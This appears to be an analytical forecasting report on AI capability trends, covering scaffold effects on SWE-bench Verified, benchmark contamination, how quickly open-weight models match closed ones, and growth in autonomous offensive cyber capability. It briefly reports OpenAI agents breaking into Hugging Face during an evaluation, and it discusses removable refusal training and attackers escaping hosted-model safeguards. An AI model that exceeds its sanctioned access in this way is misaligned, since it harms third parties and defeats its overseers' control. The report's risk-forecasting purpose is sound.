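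The group's own training budget may understate the compute to enter into the curve, because the group can download a base model that someone else paid to pre-train. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model from April 2026, was trained with 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the group had the hardware to fine-tune this model, its starting point on the curve would be at almost ten times its own budget of 10²⁴ FLOP.

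## SWE-bench Verified: separate forecasts for ordinary and best agents

How much a group can do with a downloaded model also depends on the software it runs the model in. In February 2025, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues forecast in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* that by the start of 2026 frontier models would solve 54% of the software-repair tasks in SWE-bench Verified in a simple setup and 87% in the best setup available. The actual results were about 77% and 81%. The first forecast was far too low and the second somewhat too high, because simple setups had nearly caught up with elaborate ones.

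### From a release date to a benchmark score

An AI agent consists of a model and a scaffold, the software that carries out the model's commands on a computer and shows it the results. Pimpale and colleagues predicted agents' scores in two steps. They first fitted a straight line to the Chatbot Arena ratings of frontier models over time, then an S-curve that converts a rating into a benchmark score:

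rating = a + b · date

score = σ(c + d · rating)

Suppose, for illustration, that the top rating rises by 90 points a year and every 60 points adds one logit to the score. The score then gains 1.5 logits a year, enough to go from 40% to 75%. Together the two steps produce a logistic curve over time, the same shape that a forecaster could fit to the scores directly. Forecasting ratings first is useful because that step can use every model with an Arena rating, including models that nobody has run on SWE-bench.

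This was one of six variants. Each predicted the benchmark score from either release date or training compute, and did so directly, through the Arena rating, or through the first principal component, a single number that captures most of what a model's scores on several benchmarks have in common. Pimpale and colleagues backtested the variants on 38 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, fitting each to older models and measuring its error on newer ones. The variant that used release date and the Arena rating had the second-smallest error, and they chose it for the agent forecasts. It is also practical, because release dates and Arena ratings are public for most leading models, while training compute often isn't.

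The backtest could not check the part of the forecast that later failed. On the leaderboard's benchmarks, models give answers rather than act as agents, so scaffolds play no role. For agents, the forecast needed separate results from simple scaffolds and from the best ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, scored 33% with a simple scaffold and 62.2% with the best.

### Results at the start of 2026

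For ordinary agents, the fairest comparison is the benchmark's own "bash only" ranking. SWE-bench runs every model in mini-SWE-agent, a small program that gives the model a terminal and no other tools. In *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, Willison (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 came first with 76.8% and the tenth model scored 70.0%, so the 54% forecast was far too low for the leading models.

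Models had passed 54% much earlier. Mini-SWE-agent reached 65% in July 2025. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 52.8% with the same agent. Anthropic released that model the same month Pimpale and colleagues published their forecast.

The best reported score was 80.9%, also from Opus 4.5 but in Anthropic's own setup. ITPro's *Anthropic announces Claude Opus 4.5, the new AI coding frontrunner* called it a new record. There's AI For That's *SWE-bench Verified*, which lists developers' reported scores, has Opus 4.7 at 87.6% on 16 April 2026, so the best agents reached 87% about three months late.

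The two forecasts erred in opposite directions, which suggests that the assumption about scaffolds failed. Faster growth in general ability alone would have made both forecasts too low. On the logit scale, the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet's two scores was 1.2, and the forecasts implied a gap of 1.7 by January 2026. The actual gap for Opus 4.5 was about 0.25. Some of the narrowing may come from a better simple scaffold, since mini-SWE-agent didn't exist when Pimpale and colleagues made the forecast.

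Other forecasters also expected too much from the best agents. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that 421 survey respondents gave a median forecast of 88% for the end of 2025. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress, predicted a best score of 85% by mid-2025. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* acknowledges that the actual best score was 74.5%. These forecasters did not all use the same method, so the benchmark itself may partly explain why their forecasts were too high.

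### The Cybench and RE-Bench forecasts

Pimpale and colleagues made similar forecasts for two other benchmarks. Cybench has 40 challenges from hacking competitions. RE-Bench has seven open-ended machine-learning problems, where a score of 0 matches the starting code's performance and 1 matches that of human experts. The outcomes for both come from Epoch AI's review of the survey.

| Benchmark and setup | Forecast for January 2026 | Survey median | Outcome |
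|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, simple | 54% | – | 76.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified, best | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, simple | 55% | – | no matching result |
| Cybench, best | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The Cybench outcome is less precise than it looks, because developers often leave out challenges that are hard to run. *Cybench*, a set of notes on an Anthropic system card, reports that Opus 4.5 averaged 89% for single attempts on 35 of the 40 challenges. Even if the model had failed the other five, it would have scored 78%, still well above the forecast for the best agents. The simple-agent forecast of 55% was therefore probably also too low, unless Anthropic's setup added more than 20 points. Opus 4.6 solved all 35 on every attempt in February 2026.

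The RE-Bench result comes from Gemini 3 Pro on only five of the seven problems. Even if it had scored zero on the other two, its average would have been 0.81, so the RE-Bench forecast was also too low. An S-curve capped at 1 could not have predicted a score of 1.13, but the forecast was so far below 1 that a cap can't be the main reason for the miss.

Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their method might be too conservative because it ignored recent gains from letting models reason for longer. This omission is a likely reason for the misses on Cybench and RE-Bench. The Arena rating may also have contributed, since it mostly reflects everyday requests.

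The survey's forecasters made the same mistake on Cybench for a different reason. Many thought developers would avoid publishing high hacking scores for fear of scrutiny. The two Cybench errors mattered most for anyone preparing for dangerous capabilities, because both underestimated the best agents.

### One model, many scores

A model's score on an agent benchmark depends on the scaffold, the number of attempts and the token budget, so the choice between best and typical results applies within a single model as well as between models.

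The choice of scaffold usually affects scores most. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that switching scaffolds changed GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points and that of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model, by up to 15.

Extra attempts also raise scores. In *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder Next solved 72.4% of the tasks in one attempt and 78.2% in at least one of two attempts. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor, a second attempt raised its score from 57.8% to 69.8%. Users benefit only if they can tell which attempt worked, as an attacker testing an exploit usually can.

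A larger token budget helps a model only if it was running out of tokens. In METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), raising Opus 4.5's budget from 8 to 32 million tokens barely changed its time horizon.

Changes in elicitation can also look like progress over time. Epoch AI reports on its *SWE-bench Verified* page that scores rose significantly after it improved its scaffold and raised its token limits in February 2026. Its chart now leaves out the earlier results by default.

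### Whether the gap has shrunk

The table compares simple agents with the best agent or the developer's own. The first row uses scores from Pimpale and colleagues' paper. The other rows use mini-SWE-agent as the simple agent. Most of their scores come from the survey of agent design, but the simple-agent score for Opus 4.7 comes from Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, an independent set of 88 results.

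| Model | Simple agent | Best or developer's setup | Gap in points | Gap in logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33% | 62.2% | 29 | 1.21 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.8% | 63.7% | 11 | 0.45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.9% | 72.7% | 8 | 0.36 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.2% | 76.2% | 2 | 0.11 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.8% | 80.9% | 4 | 0.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 82.0% | 87.6% | 6 | 0.44 |

In percentage points, the gap is much smaller than it was in early 2025. On the logit scale, most of the fall came between the first two models, with no clear trend after that. The comparison is also rough, because scores for the same model and agent can differ between evaluators. For OpenAI's GPT-5 family, the survey lists 72.8% with mini-SWE-agent and 80.0% with OpenAI's scaffold, a gap of 7 points. Vals AI got 75.8% from GPT-5.2 with mini-SWE-agent, 3 points more than the benchmark's own run of the same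 model.

Some elaborate scaffolds now do worse than the simple mini-SWE-agent. In Vals AI's tests, Opus 4.8 solved 88.6% of the tasks with mini-SWE-agent and 85.8% with Claude Code, Anthropic's commercial coding tool. GPT-5.5 solved 82.6% with mini-SWE-agent and 76.4% with Codex, OpenAI's equivalent. The commercial tools also cost less to run ($0.67 per task for Claude Code, against $1.92 for mini-SWE-agent), so they may have scored lower partly because they stopped sooner.

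METR found no clear advantage for the commercial tools either. When it resampled its results many times, Claude Code beat METR's own general-purpose scaffolds in 50.7% of the samples for Opus 4.5, and Codex beat them in 14.5% for GPT-5. METR points out that both tools are built for a user who checks in on the work, whereas its tests have no user. In some runs, GPT-5 in Codex still ended by offering the user further help.

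A likely reason for the narrowing is that developers now train models to plan, search through code and correct their own mistakes, which scaffolds once had to organize for them. If so, weaker models should still gain a lot from a good scaffold, and they do. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety, compares a terminal-only scaffold with Codex:

| Model | Terminal only | Codex | Gain |
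|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | 54.7% | 4.2 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3% | 50.7% | 12.4 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4% | 52.1% | 14.7 |

The largest model leads the smallest by 13 points in the terminal-only scaffold but by less than 3 in Codex. Testing every model with the same simple agent can therefore exaggerate the gap between the best model and a typical one, and make a small model look safer than it would be with a good scaffold.

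The narrowing may not extend to other kinds of work. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analyzed 18 models on benchmarks covering web browsing, scientific research and programming. After controlling for benchmark and run cost, the choice of scaffold explained more of the variation in scores than the choice of model. In the strongest cases, a specialized scaffold reached the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the cost. They had too little data over time to tell whether these effects are growing or shrinking.

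### Flawed tests and memorized answers

Each task in SWE-bench Verified gives a model the code of a real project and a description of a fault. The model writes a fix, which passes if it satisfies tests the model can't see. Some of those tests reject correct fixes. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), experienced engineers checked the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs, and found serious flaws in 59.4%. One test required a function called `get_annotation`, a name the task description never mentioned.

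That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. If no model could solve them, the highest possible score would be about 84%, so the forecast of 87% could not have come true. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that only 5 to 10% of the problems were faulty. It doubted that faulty problems were keeping scores near 80%, partly because models had collectively solved 87% of the benchmark.

Even the smaller estimate could explain the miss. Pimpale and colleagues set the top of their S-curve at 100%, but suppose 10% of the tasks were unsolvable. If we start from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's best score and keep the same forecast growth in logits, but apply it to the share of solvable tasks solved, the forecast for January 2026 is 81%, almost exactly the actual result.

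But later models scored well above any such ceiling. By September 2026, Claude Opus 5 had solved 97% of the tasks with mini-SWE-agent, according to Vals AI, which has stopped running the benchmark because scores are so high. The model failed only 15 tasks, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82 problems that OpenAI considers seriously flawed. It may have guessed what the hidden tests checked for, or the answers may have been in its training data.

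OpenAI found signs that earlier models had memorized some of the solutions. The tasks come from public projects, and GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce details of some original fixes, in places word for word. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one of them, the tests required a specific parameter name, which GPT-5.2 recalled from a later version of the software.

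Leaked answers can't explain why the 54% forecast was too low. Opus 4.5 solved 384 of the 500 tasks with the simple agent, 114 more than forecast, so the forecast would be right only if all 114 came from memorized answers. GPT-5.2's 31 suspicious successes amount to only 6 percentage points. The error in the 87% forecast is harder to interpret, because flawed tests lowered the best score and leaked answers raised it by an unknown amount. OpenAI now recommends SWE-bench Pro, where it found fewer and milder cases of leaked answers.

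A fix can also pass the tests and still be poor. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of three of the projects reviewed 296 AI-written fixes without knowing who had written them. They would have rejected roughly half of those that passed the tests. They accepted only 68% of the human fixes that these projects had adopted. After METR adjusted for this strictness, the models' acceptance rate was still 24 percentage points below their test scores on average.

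Using five models, METR also estimated that the acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR kept only the four models that were state of the art at release, dropping GPT-5, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. The sample is too small to show whether useful work is improving more slowly than test scores.

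METR thinks better prompting could resolve many of the maintainers' objections, since each model had only one attempt and got no feedback. Maintainers rejected some of the code over style or the project's coding standards. An attacker has little reason to care about either, so the share of attempts that work may be the more relevant figure for code meant to break into a computer.

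## Open-weight models: how long a frontier capability takes to spread

Most of the models that set records on SWE-bench are closed, so people can use them only through services the developer controls. An attacker who wants to escape that control has to wait for an open-weight model with the same ability. The best-known estimate of that wait for 2026 is about four months, but it counts open models as having caught up even when they are probably still a little weaker. Open-weight models took eight or nine months to fully match several of the leading closed models of 2025, and models small enough to run on a gaming computer are about a year behind.

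### Calculating the delay

Suppose an open-weight model released on date D has a score of S. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, calculates its delay as

delay = D − T

where T is the earliest date on which any closed model scored at least S. On a chart, this is the horizontal distance from the open model back to the frontier envelope.

The Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and Epoch AI gives it an ECI of 157.3. The first model to exceed that score was OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, which raised the record from 156.2 to 158.6 on 5 March. K3 was therefore 133 days, or 4.4 months, behind. Moonshot at first offered K3 only as a hosted service. It released the weights on 27 July (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*), so the delay was 4.7 months for anyone who needed to download the model.

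K3's 90% interval is wide, running from 154.7 to 159.7. The frontier reached the bottom of that range in December 2025 and the top in April 2026, so the delay at launch could be from 2.8 to 7.1 months. GPT-5.4 Pro's interval, 156.1 to 161.2, overlaps with K3's, so K3 may be the better model.

A gap in points also converts into months:

months behind = 12 × gap in points / frontier's points per year

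On its launch day, K3 was 6.1 points below Epoch AI's trend line for the frontier, which rises 14 points a year. That put K3 about five months behind. This lag is slightly longer than 4.4 months because the line passed 157.3 in February, before any model did.

### How long a closed model stays unmatched

The delay on release day can be misleadingly short. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B was only a month behind when it came out in July 2024, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet had passed its score the month before. But it was also the first open-weight model in Epoch AI's table to match GPT-4, which was by then 16 months old. To forecast how long a new capability will stay closed, it is better to start from the closed model and count forwards:

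| Closed model | Score | Released | First open-weight model to match it | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 126.2 | March 2023 | Llama 3.1-405B, July 2024 | 16 months |
| o1-mini | 136.6 | September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 4 months |
| o1 | 142.7 | December 2024 | Qwen3-235B-Thinking, July 2025 | 7 months |
| o3 | 147.1 | April 2025 | Kimi K2.5, January 2026 | 9 months |
| GPT-5 | 150.0 | August 2025 | GLM-5.1, April 2026 | 8 months |
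| Gemini 3 Pro | 153.1 | November 2025 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 8 months |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 156.2 | February 2026 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 5 months |

GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Fable 5 had no open-weight match by mid-August 2026, when the data end. The average wait for recent closed models therefore looks shorter than it will eventually be, because it so far includes only the models that were matched quickly.

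Epoch AI's own estimate avoids the release-day problem by averaging the delay over every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model so far and found the most recent record-setting model that was not significantly better, meaning that the open model scored higher in at least 5% of resampled versions of the data. The average delay was four months. It rose to six months when Epoch AI required the open model's central score to be higher.

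Under the 5% rule, noisier scores make the measured delay shorter. The average gap in points, which doesn't depend on the rule, was 8 (90% interval 7 to 11), or about seven months at the frontier's usual rate of improvement. So six or seven months is a better estimate of how long open-weight models take to fully match the frontier.

### Whether the delay is changing

If open-weight models stay a fixed time d behind, their best score at time t is the frontier's score at t − d:

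O(t) = F(t − d)

If the delay is constant, the open-weight line is a copy of the frontier line shifted to the right, and both rise at the same rate. The gap in points equals the delay multiplied by that rate, so it can grow even when the delay doesn't. With a six-month delay, the gap would have been 3 points when the frontier gained 6 points a year, and 7 points once it gained 14. Someone looking only at the scores would have thought open models were falling further behind.

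A changing delay has only a small effect on open models' growth rate. If the delay grows from three months to four over a year, open models make eleven months' worth of frontier progress in that year, gaining 12.8 points instead of 14. With error bars several points wide, nobody could detect that difference by comparing the slopes.

The published estimates disagree on whether open models are catching up. In October 2025, Epoch AI put the average delay at three months and the gap at 7 points, so both had grown slightly by early 2026. For hacking skills, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the delay had shrunk. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, put the best open models 4 to 7 months behind, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used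 a version of the ECI built from hacking benchmarks and got a figure near the top of AISI's range. The newest general estimate is shorter. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculated that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind on 3 December, while another open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports the most favorable results for open models. It fitted trends to METR's time horizons and found a delay of about 4.4 months, with the horizon doubling every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. But METR's own estimate of the frontier doubling time is 131 days (4.3 months), and using it removes most of the difference between the open and closed rates. Mozilla's result is therefore weak evidence that the delay is shrinking.

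### Models that run on one graphics card

Releasing the weights doesn't let everyone run the model. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and its files take up 1.56 terabytes, almost 50 times the memory of Nvidia's RTX 5090, a top gaming card that cost under $2,500 in 2025.

In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated the delay for models that fit on one such card. It set the limit at 28 billion parameters for the older RTX 4090 and 40 billion for the RTX 5090, assuming users compress each parameter to about 4 bits. It fitted one line to the best models under the limit and another to the frontier, and measured the average distance between them. The small models were 6.3 months behind on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a little over 7 months behind on GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro, and 12.4 months behind on Chatbot Arena.

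The limit of 40 billion parameters assumes a context of about 8,000 tokens. Reasoning models can average 20,000 tokens in a single answer, and storing that many would leave room in the card's memory for only about 25 billion parameters. The real delay is therefore probably longer for problems that need long answers.

Newer scores don't suggest that this delay has shrunk. Google's Gemma 4 31B, released in April 2026, has an ECI of 142.4, which the frontier had passed with o1 more than 15 months earlier. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B, released the same month, scored 145.0, which o3 had passed a year earlier. However, Epoch AI's table may be missing a better small model.

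### Whether equal scores mean equal ability

The measured delay also depends on the test. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June 2026, was probably the best open-weight model at the time, according to the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). Evaluators matched it with very different closed models:

| Test | Closed model at a similar level | Delay |
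|---|---|---|
| Z.ai's own assessment of coding | Between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | Up to 2 months |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (yaroslavvb) | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| Short hacking tasks (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| All subjects (CAISI) | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| Attacks on simulated networks (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.5 | 7 months |
| ECI (Epoch AI) | Gemini 3 Pro | 7 months |

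For DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, the developer's own assessment gives the shortest delay. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, the model was about level with closed models that were two months old. CAISI (2026) used nine benchmarks it had committed to in advance, two of them not public, and found V4 Pro about eight months behind. Epoch AI's table gives nearly the same delay, 8.5 months.

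Training aimed at well-known benchmarks could explain part of the difference. On SWE-bench Verified, a public test in which models repair programs, CAISI measured 74% for V4 Pro and 79% for Claude Opus 4.6. On PortBench, a private test in which models translate programs into another programming language, the scores were 44% and 60%. Both tests measure software engineering, but the gap in logits is more than twice as large on the private one. Translating programs is a different skill from repairing them, so this comparison can't prove that DeepSeek trained for the public test.

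Another reason for apparent parity is that some tests have become too easy. On GPQA-Diamond, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% and Opus 4.8 scored 90.9%, and on the three mathematics tests both scored above 95%. Such scores are weak evidence of which model would do better on harder problems. On a new test of reasoning about photographs of partly assembled IKEA furniture, the best score by a closed model rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, and open-weight models were about seven months behind, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Developers had little chance to prepare for that test, so the result supports the longer estimates of the lag.

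Distillation may also produce models that match their teachers on common tasks but not on rarer ones. The Decoder reports that Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models, and argues that K3's weak hacking results fit the accusation. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3 performed far below the newest closed models. This result is weak evidence of copying, because K3 would also have done badly if Moonshot had trained it less on hacking. K3 was also behind the newest models on the ECI. If open developers depend on distillation, closed laboratories could lengthen the delay by restricting access to their best models.

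Some errors make open models look worse than they are. AISI didn't tune its setup for the open models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5 to 10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai recommends.

### Biological knowledge and the date that matters

In virology, a delay of a few months in the spread of a capability could affect public safety. The Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio and other groups published in April 2025, has 322 questions about problems in virus laboratories. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%. A frontier model had therefore passed expert level on this test by 16 April 2025, when OpenAI released o3, and weaker models may have done so earlier.

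General ability gives a rough date for when open-weight models reached expert level in virology. Kimi K2.5 was the first to match o3 on the ECI, on 27 January 2026, about nine months after o3. Since o3 scored almost twice the experts' average, a weaker open model could have reached expert level earlier. But an open model with the same general score as o3 could be worse at virology, especially if its developer had removed virology material from the training data. Answering questions about laboratory problems is also easier than solving them at the bench, so neither date shows when a novice could produce a dangerous virus.

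The delay matters because a developer can control how people use a hosted model. It can monitor requests, block dangerous ones, ban users, fix weaknesses in its safeguards and withdraw the model. AISI points out that developers permanently lose these options once they release the weights. They can still train an open model to refuse harmful requests, but users can often remove that training easily. Even without such changes, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models in CAISI's tests, though CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct.

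A forecaster therefore needs to know when a hosted model gains a dangerous ability and when an open-weight model gains the same one. At first, the risk depends on how well the developer's safeguards work and on who can get around them, but once an open-weight model has the ability, no developer can take it back. If a hosted model gained such an ability on 1 January 2027, a four-month delay would put the second date in May, and an eight-month delay would put it in September.

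The median release is a poor guide to the second date, since a single open-weight model is enough to set that date. Rising 13 points a year from its level in the first half of 2026, the median would have reached K3's score in November, more than three months after Moonshot put the weights online. The median also includes closed models, which can raise it even though nobody can download them.

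## Offensive cyber capability: first appearance against wide availability

Of the dangerous AI capabilities, hacking has the most public data, from both repeated tests and real attacks. By most recent estimates, the length of hacking task that the best models could complete doubled every five to eight months up to early 2026, and the leading models since then have beaten those trends. No model had finished one simulated network attack before April 2026, but a downloadable model could do so by the end of July. British officials reported a rise in attacks that autumn, but these were familiar kinds of attack made faster and cheaper, so the frontier trend was a poor guide to the amount of harm.

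### How fast the tasks have lengthened

AISI measures hacking skill by giving a model a self-contained computer system and having it find and exploit the system's weaknesses. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, by 2025 models completed half of the apprentice-level tasks on average, up from just over 10% in early 2024. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* reports that the length of some cyber tasks AI can complete without human direction was doubling roughly every eight months.

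A task's length is the time a human expert would need to complete it, as in METR's time horizons. AISI timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. The longest task takes 12 hours. AISI calculates the task length at which each model succeeds 80% of the time, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length was 16 minutes.

In February 2026, AISI recalculated the trend and got a doubling time of 4.7 months, which it published that May in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

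Independent researchers have made similar estimates. Peters (2025), in *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, applied METR's method to five public benchmarks. In early 2026, Lyptus Research, an AI safety organization, made its estimate using 291 tasks, and ten security professionals helped set the human completion times. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 452* that Lyptus tested models from GPT-2 in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex in 2026.

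| Estimate | Tasks | Models in the trend | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peters, July 2025 | Five benchmarks, half a second to 25 hours | Leading releases over five years | about 5 months | 5.3× |
| AISI, November 2025 | AISI's own | Best at each date | 8 months | 2.8× |
| AISI, February 2026 | AISI's own, up to 12 hours | Best at each date since late 2024 | 4.7 months | 5.9× |
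| Lyptus, early 2026 | 291 tasks | Frontier models since 2019 | 9.8 months | 2.3× |
| Lyptus, early 2026 | 291 tasks | Frontier models since 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3× |

The growth rates are easier to compare than the levels. The best models in Peters's July 2025 study had an even chance of completing a six-minute task. Lyptus put the equivalent task length for the best models of February 2026 at a little over three hours, about 30 times as long. Treating the two results as one trend would imply a doubling roughly every two months, which neither study found. Some of the difference probably comes from better testing, since *Extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025) listed single attempts among the limitations of the earlier work.

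### Where the revisions came from

AISI revised its estimate of the doubling time from 8 months to 4.7. Over two years, the length of tasks that models can complete would grow 8-fold at the first rate and 34-fold at the second. The change probably didn't come from allowing more inference compute, the computing power a model uses while working on a task, because AISI keeps the token limit low to make results comparable over time.

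The choice of period may have mattered more. AISI's newer figure covers only the period since late 2024, when reasoning models appeared. In Lyptus's data, moving the start from 2019 to 2024 shortens the doubling time by 42%, with the same tasks and test results. AISI's revision shortened its own estimate by 41%. If AISI's earlier figure covered a longer period, the later start could account for most of the change.

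Starting the trend later shortens the doubling time only if recent models improved faster, so the speed-up would still be real. AISI also refitted the newer trend leaving out one model at a time and got doubling times between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so the result doesn't depend on any one release.

New models clearly caused the next break. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, both from April 2026, did much better than either AISI trend predicted. Going from Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes in September 2025 to eight hours takes almost five doublings, which at 4.7 months each would last until about the end of August 2027. Other models were better at hacking at the time, but even starting from one hour that September, the same doubling rate would not have reached eight hours until December 2026. By May 2026, Mythos Preview had solved all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or longer on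 every attempt.

Six tasks are too few to support an exact horizon, and AISI has human times for only a few of them. A comparison across more tasks gives a smaller jump. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index and found Mythos Preview about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead.

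The size of Mythos Preview's lead depended on which version evaluators tested. That spring, AISI's tests included The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take an expert about 20 hours. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 runs and GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10, so the two looked almost equal. A newer version of Mythos Preview then completed it in 6 of 10, while AISI put GPT-5.5 at 3 of 10. A chart with one point per model name would have left out much of the improvement between versions.

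More inference compute would have raised all these results. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon in the Lyptus study rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when the token budget increased from 2 million to 10 million. At the recent rate of progress Lyptus measured, models would take ten months to improve that much on the smaller budget.

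AISI found that newer models gain the most from extra tokens. A fixed token limit therefore probably understates the growth rate of capability as well as its level. But without the limit, the best models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate their horizons.

### What the public frontier leaves out

A forecast of when someone could first do something dangerous depends on the best result any model can achieve with strong elicitation. A standard test can fall well short of that result. In July 2026, Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack on HAWK, a method for signing digital documents. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard designed to withstand quantum computers, and experts had reviewed it for two years.

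The attack effectively halves HAWK's key strength, measured in bits. Each additional bit doubles the work an attacker must do, so halving the bits cuts that work by much more than half. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026).

The HAWK result took Mythos Preview 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs. AISI reports that its network tests, which are limited to 100 million tokens, cost roughly $85 per run with Claude Opus 4.6. The HAWK result cost over 1,000 times as much, so routine testing would almost certainly have missed it.

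Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected partners on 7 April, 16 weeks before it published the attack. A forecaster who dated the ability from the published result would probably have placed it months too late.

Forecasters can't run such a test on a model they have no access to. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December 2026, says that each company, while testing unreleased models, separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government first, named no algorithms and are withholding their methods.

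Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). Neither the agency nor the companies saw an immediate threat to the public. The companies said the newer US post-quantum standards were unaffected.

A chart of public models could not have shown when these offensive cyber abilities first appeared. Two companies reached such results separately, which makes a single lucky run less likely and suggests that other laboratories may soon reach them too.

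Sometimes a developer gives a partial warning. In August 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached its "Critical" level for hacking. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. Outsiders could infer from the disclosure that the frontier had probably moved, but not how far.

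If unreleased models are three months ahead of public ones and the horizon doubles every 4.7 months, their horizon is roughly 1.6 times as long. At six months ahead, it is about 2.4 times as long. These figures assume smooth progress, so they would be too low just after a jump like the one in April 2026.

Harm can also occur before any outsider uses a model. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation, as METR described in an independent investigation that August.

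### From the first success to a downloadable model

One clear threshold for comparing when a capability first appears with when it spreads is completing The Last Ones, a simulated attack, at least once in ten attempts without human help. Mythos Preview was the first model to do so, and its release to partners on 7 April 2026 gives the frontier date. The true date was earlier, because Anthropic already had the model.

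Kimi K3 was the first open-weight model known to have done so, completing the attack in one of ten attempts, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on national AI capability. Moonshot released the model's weights on 27 July, so the delay was 111 days.

Estimates of the average delay would have given a later date. Lyptus had found that the newest open-weight model it tested was 5.7 months behind, which implies late September. AISI's estimate of 4 to 7 months implies a date between early August and early November. Both estimates compare models' general performance on hacking tasks, whereas a single success was enough to meet this threshold.

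The answer changes under a stricter threshold, such as completing more than half of attempts. The newer version of Mythos Preview did this by May, but K3 was far from doing so. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models.

| Threshold on The Last Ones | Frontier date | Spread date |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 success in 10 attempts | 7 April 2026 or earlier | 27 July 2026 |
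| More than half of attempts | May 2026 or earlier | Not reached by Kimi K3 |

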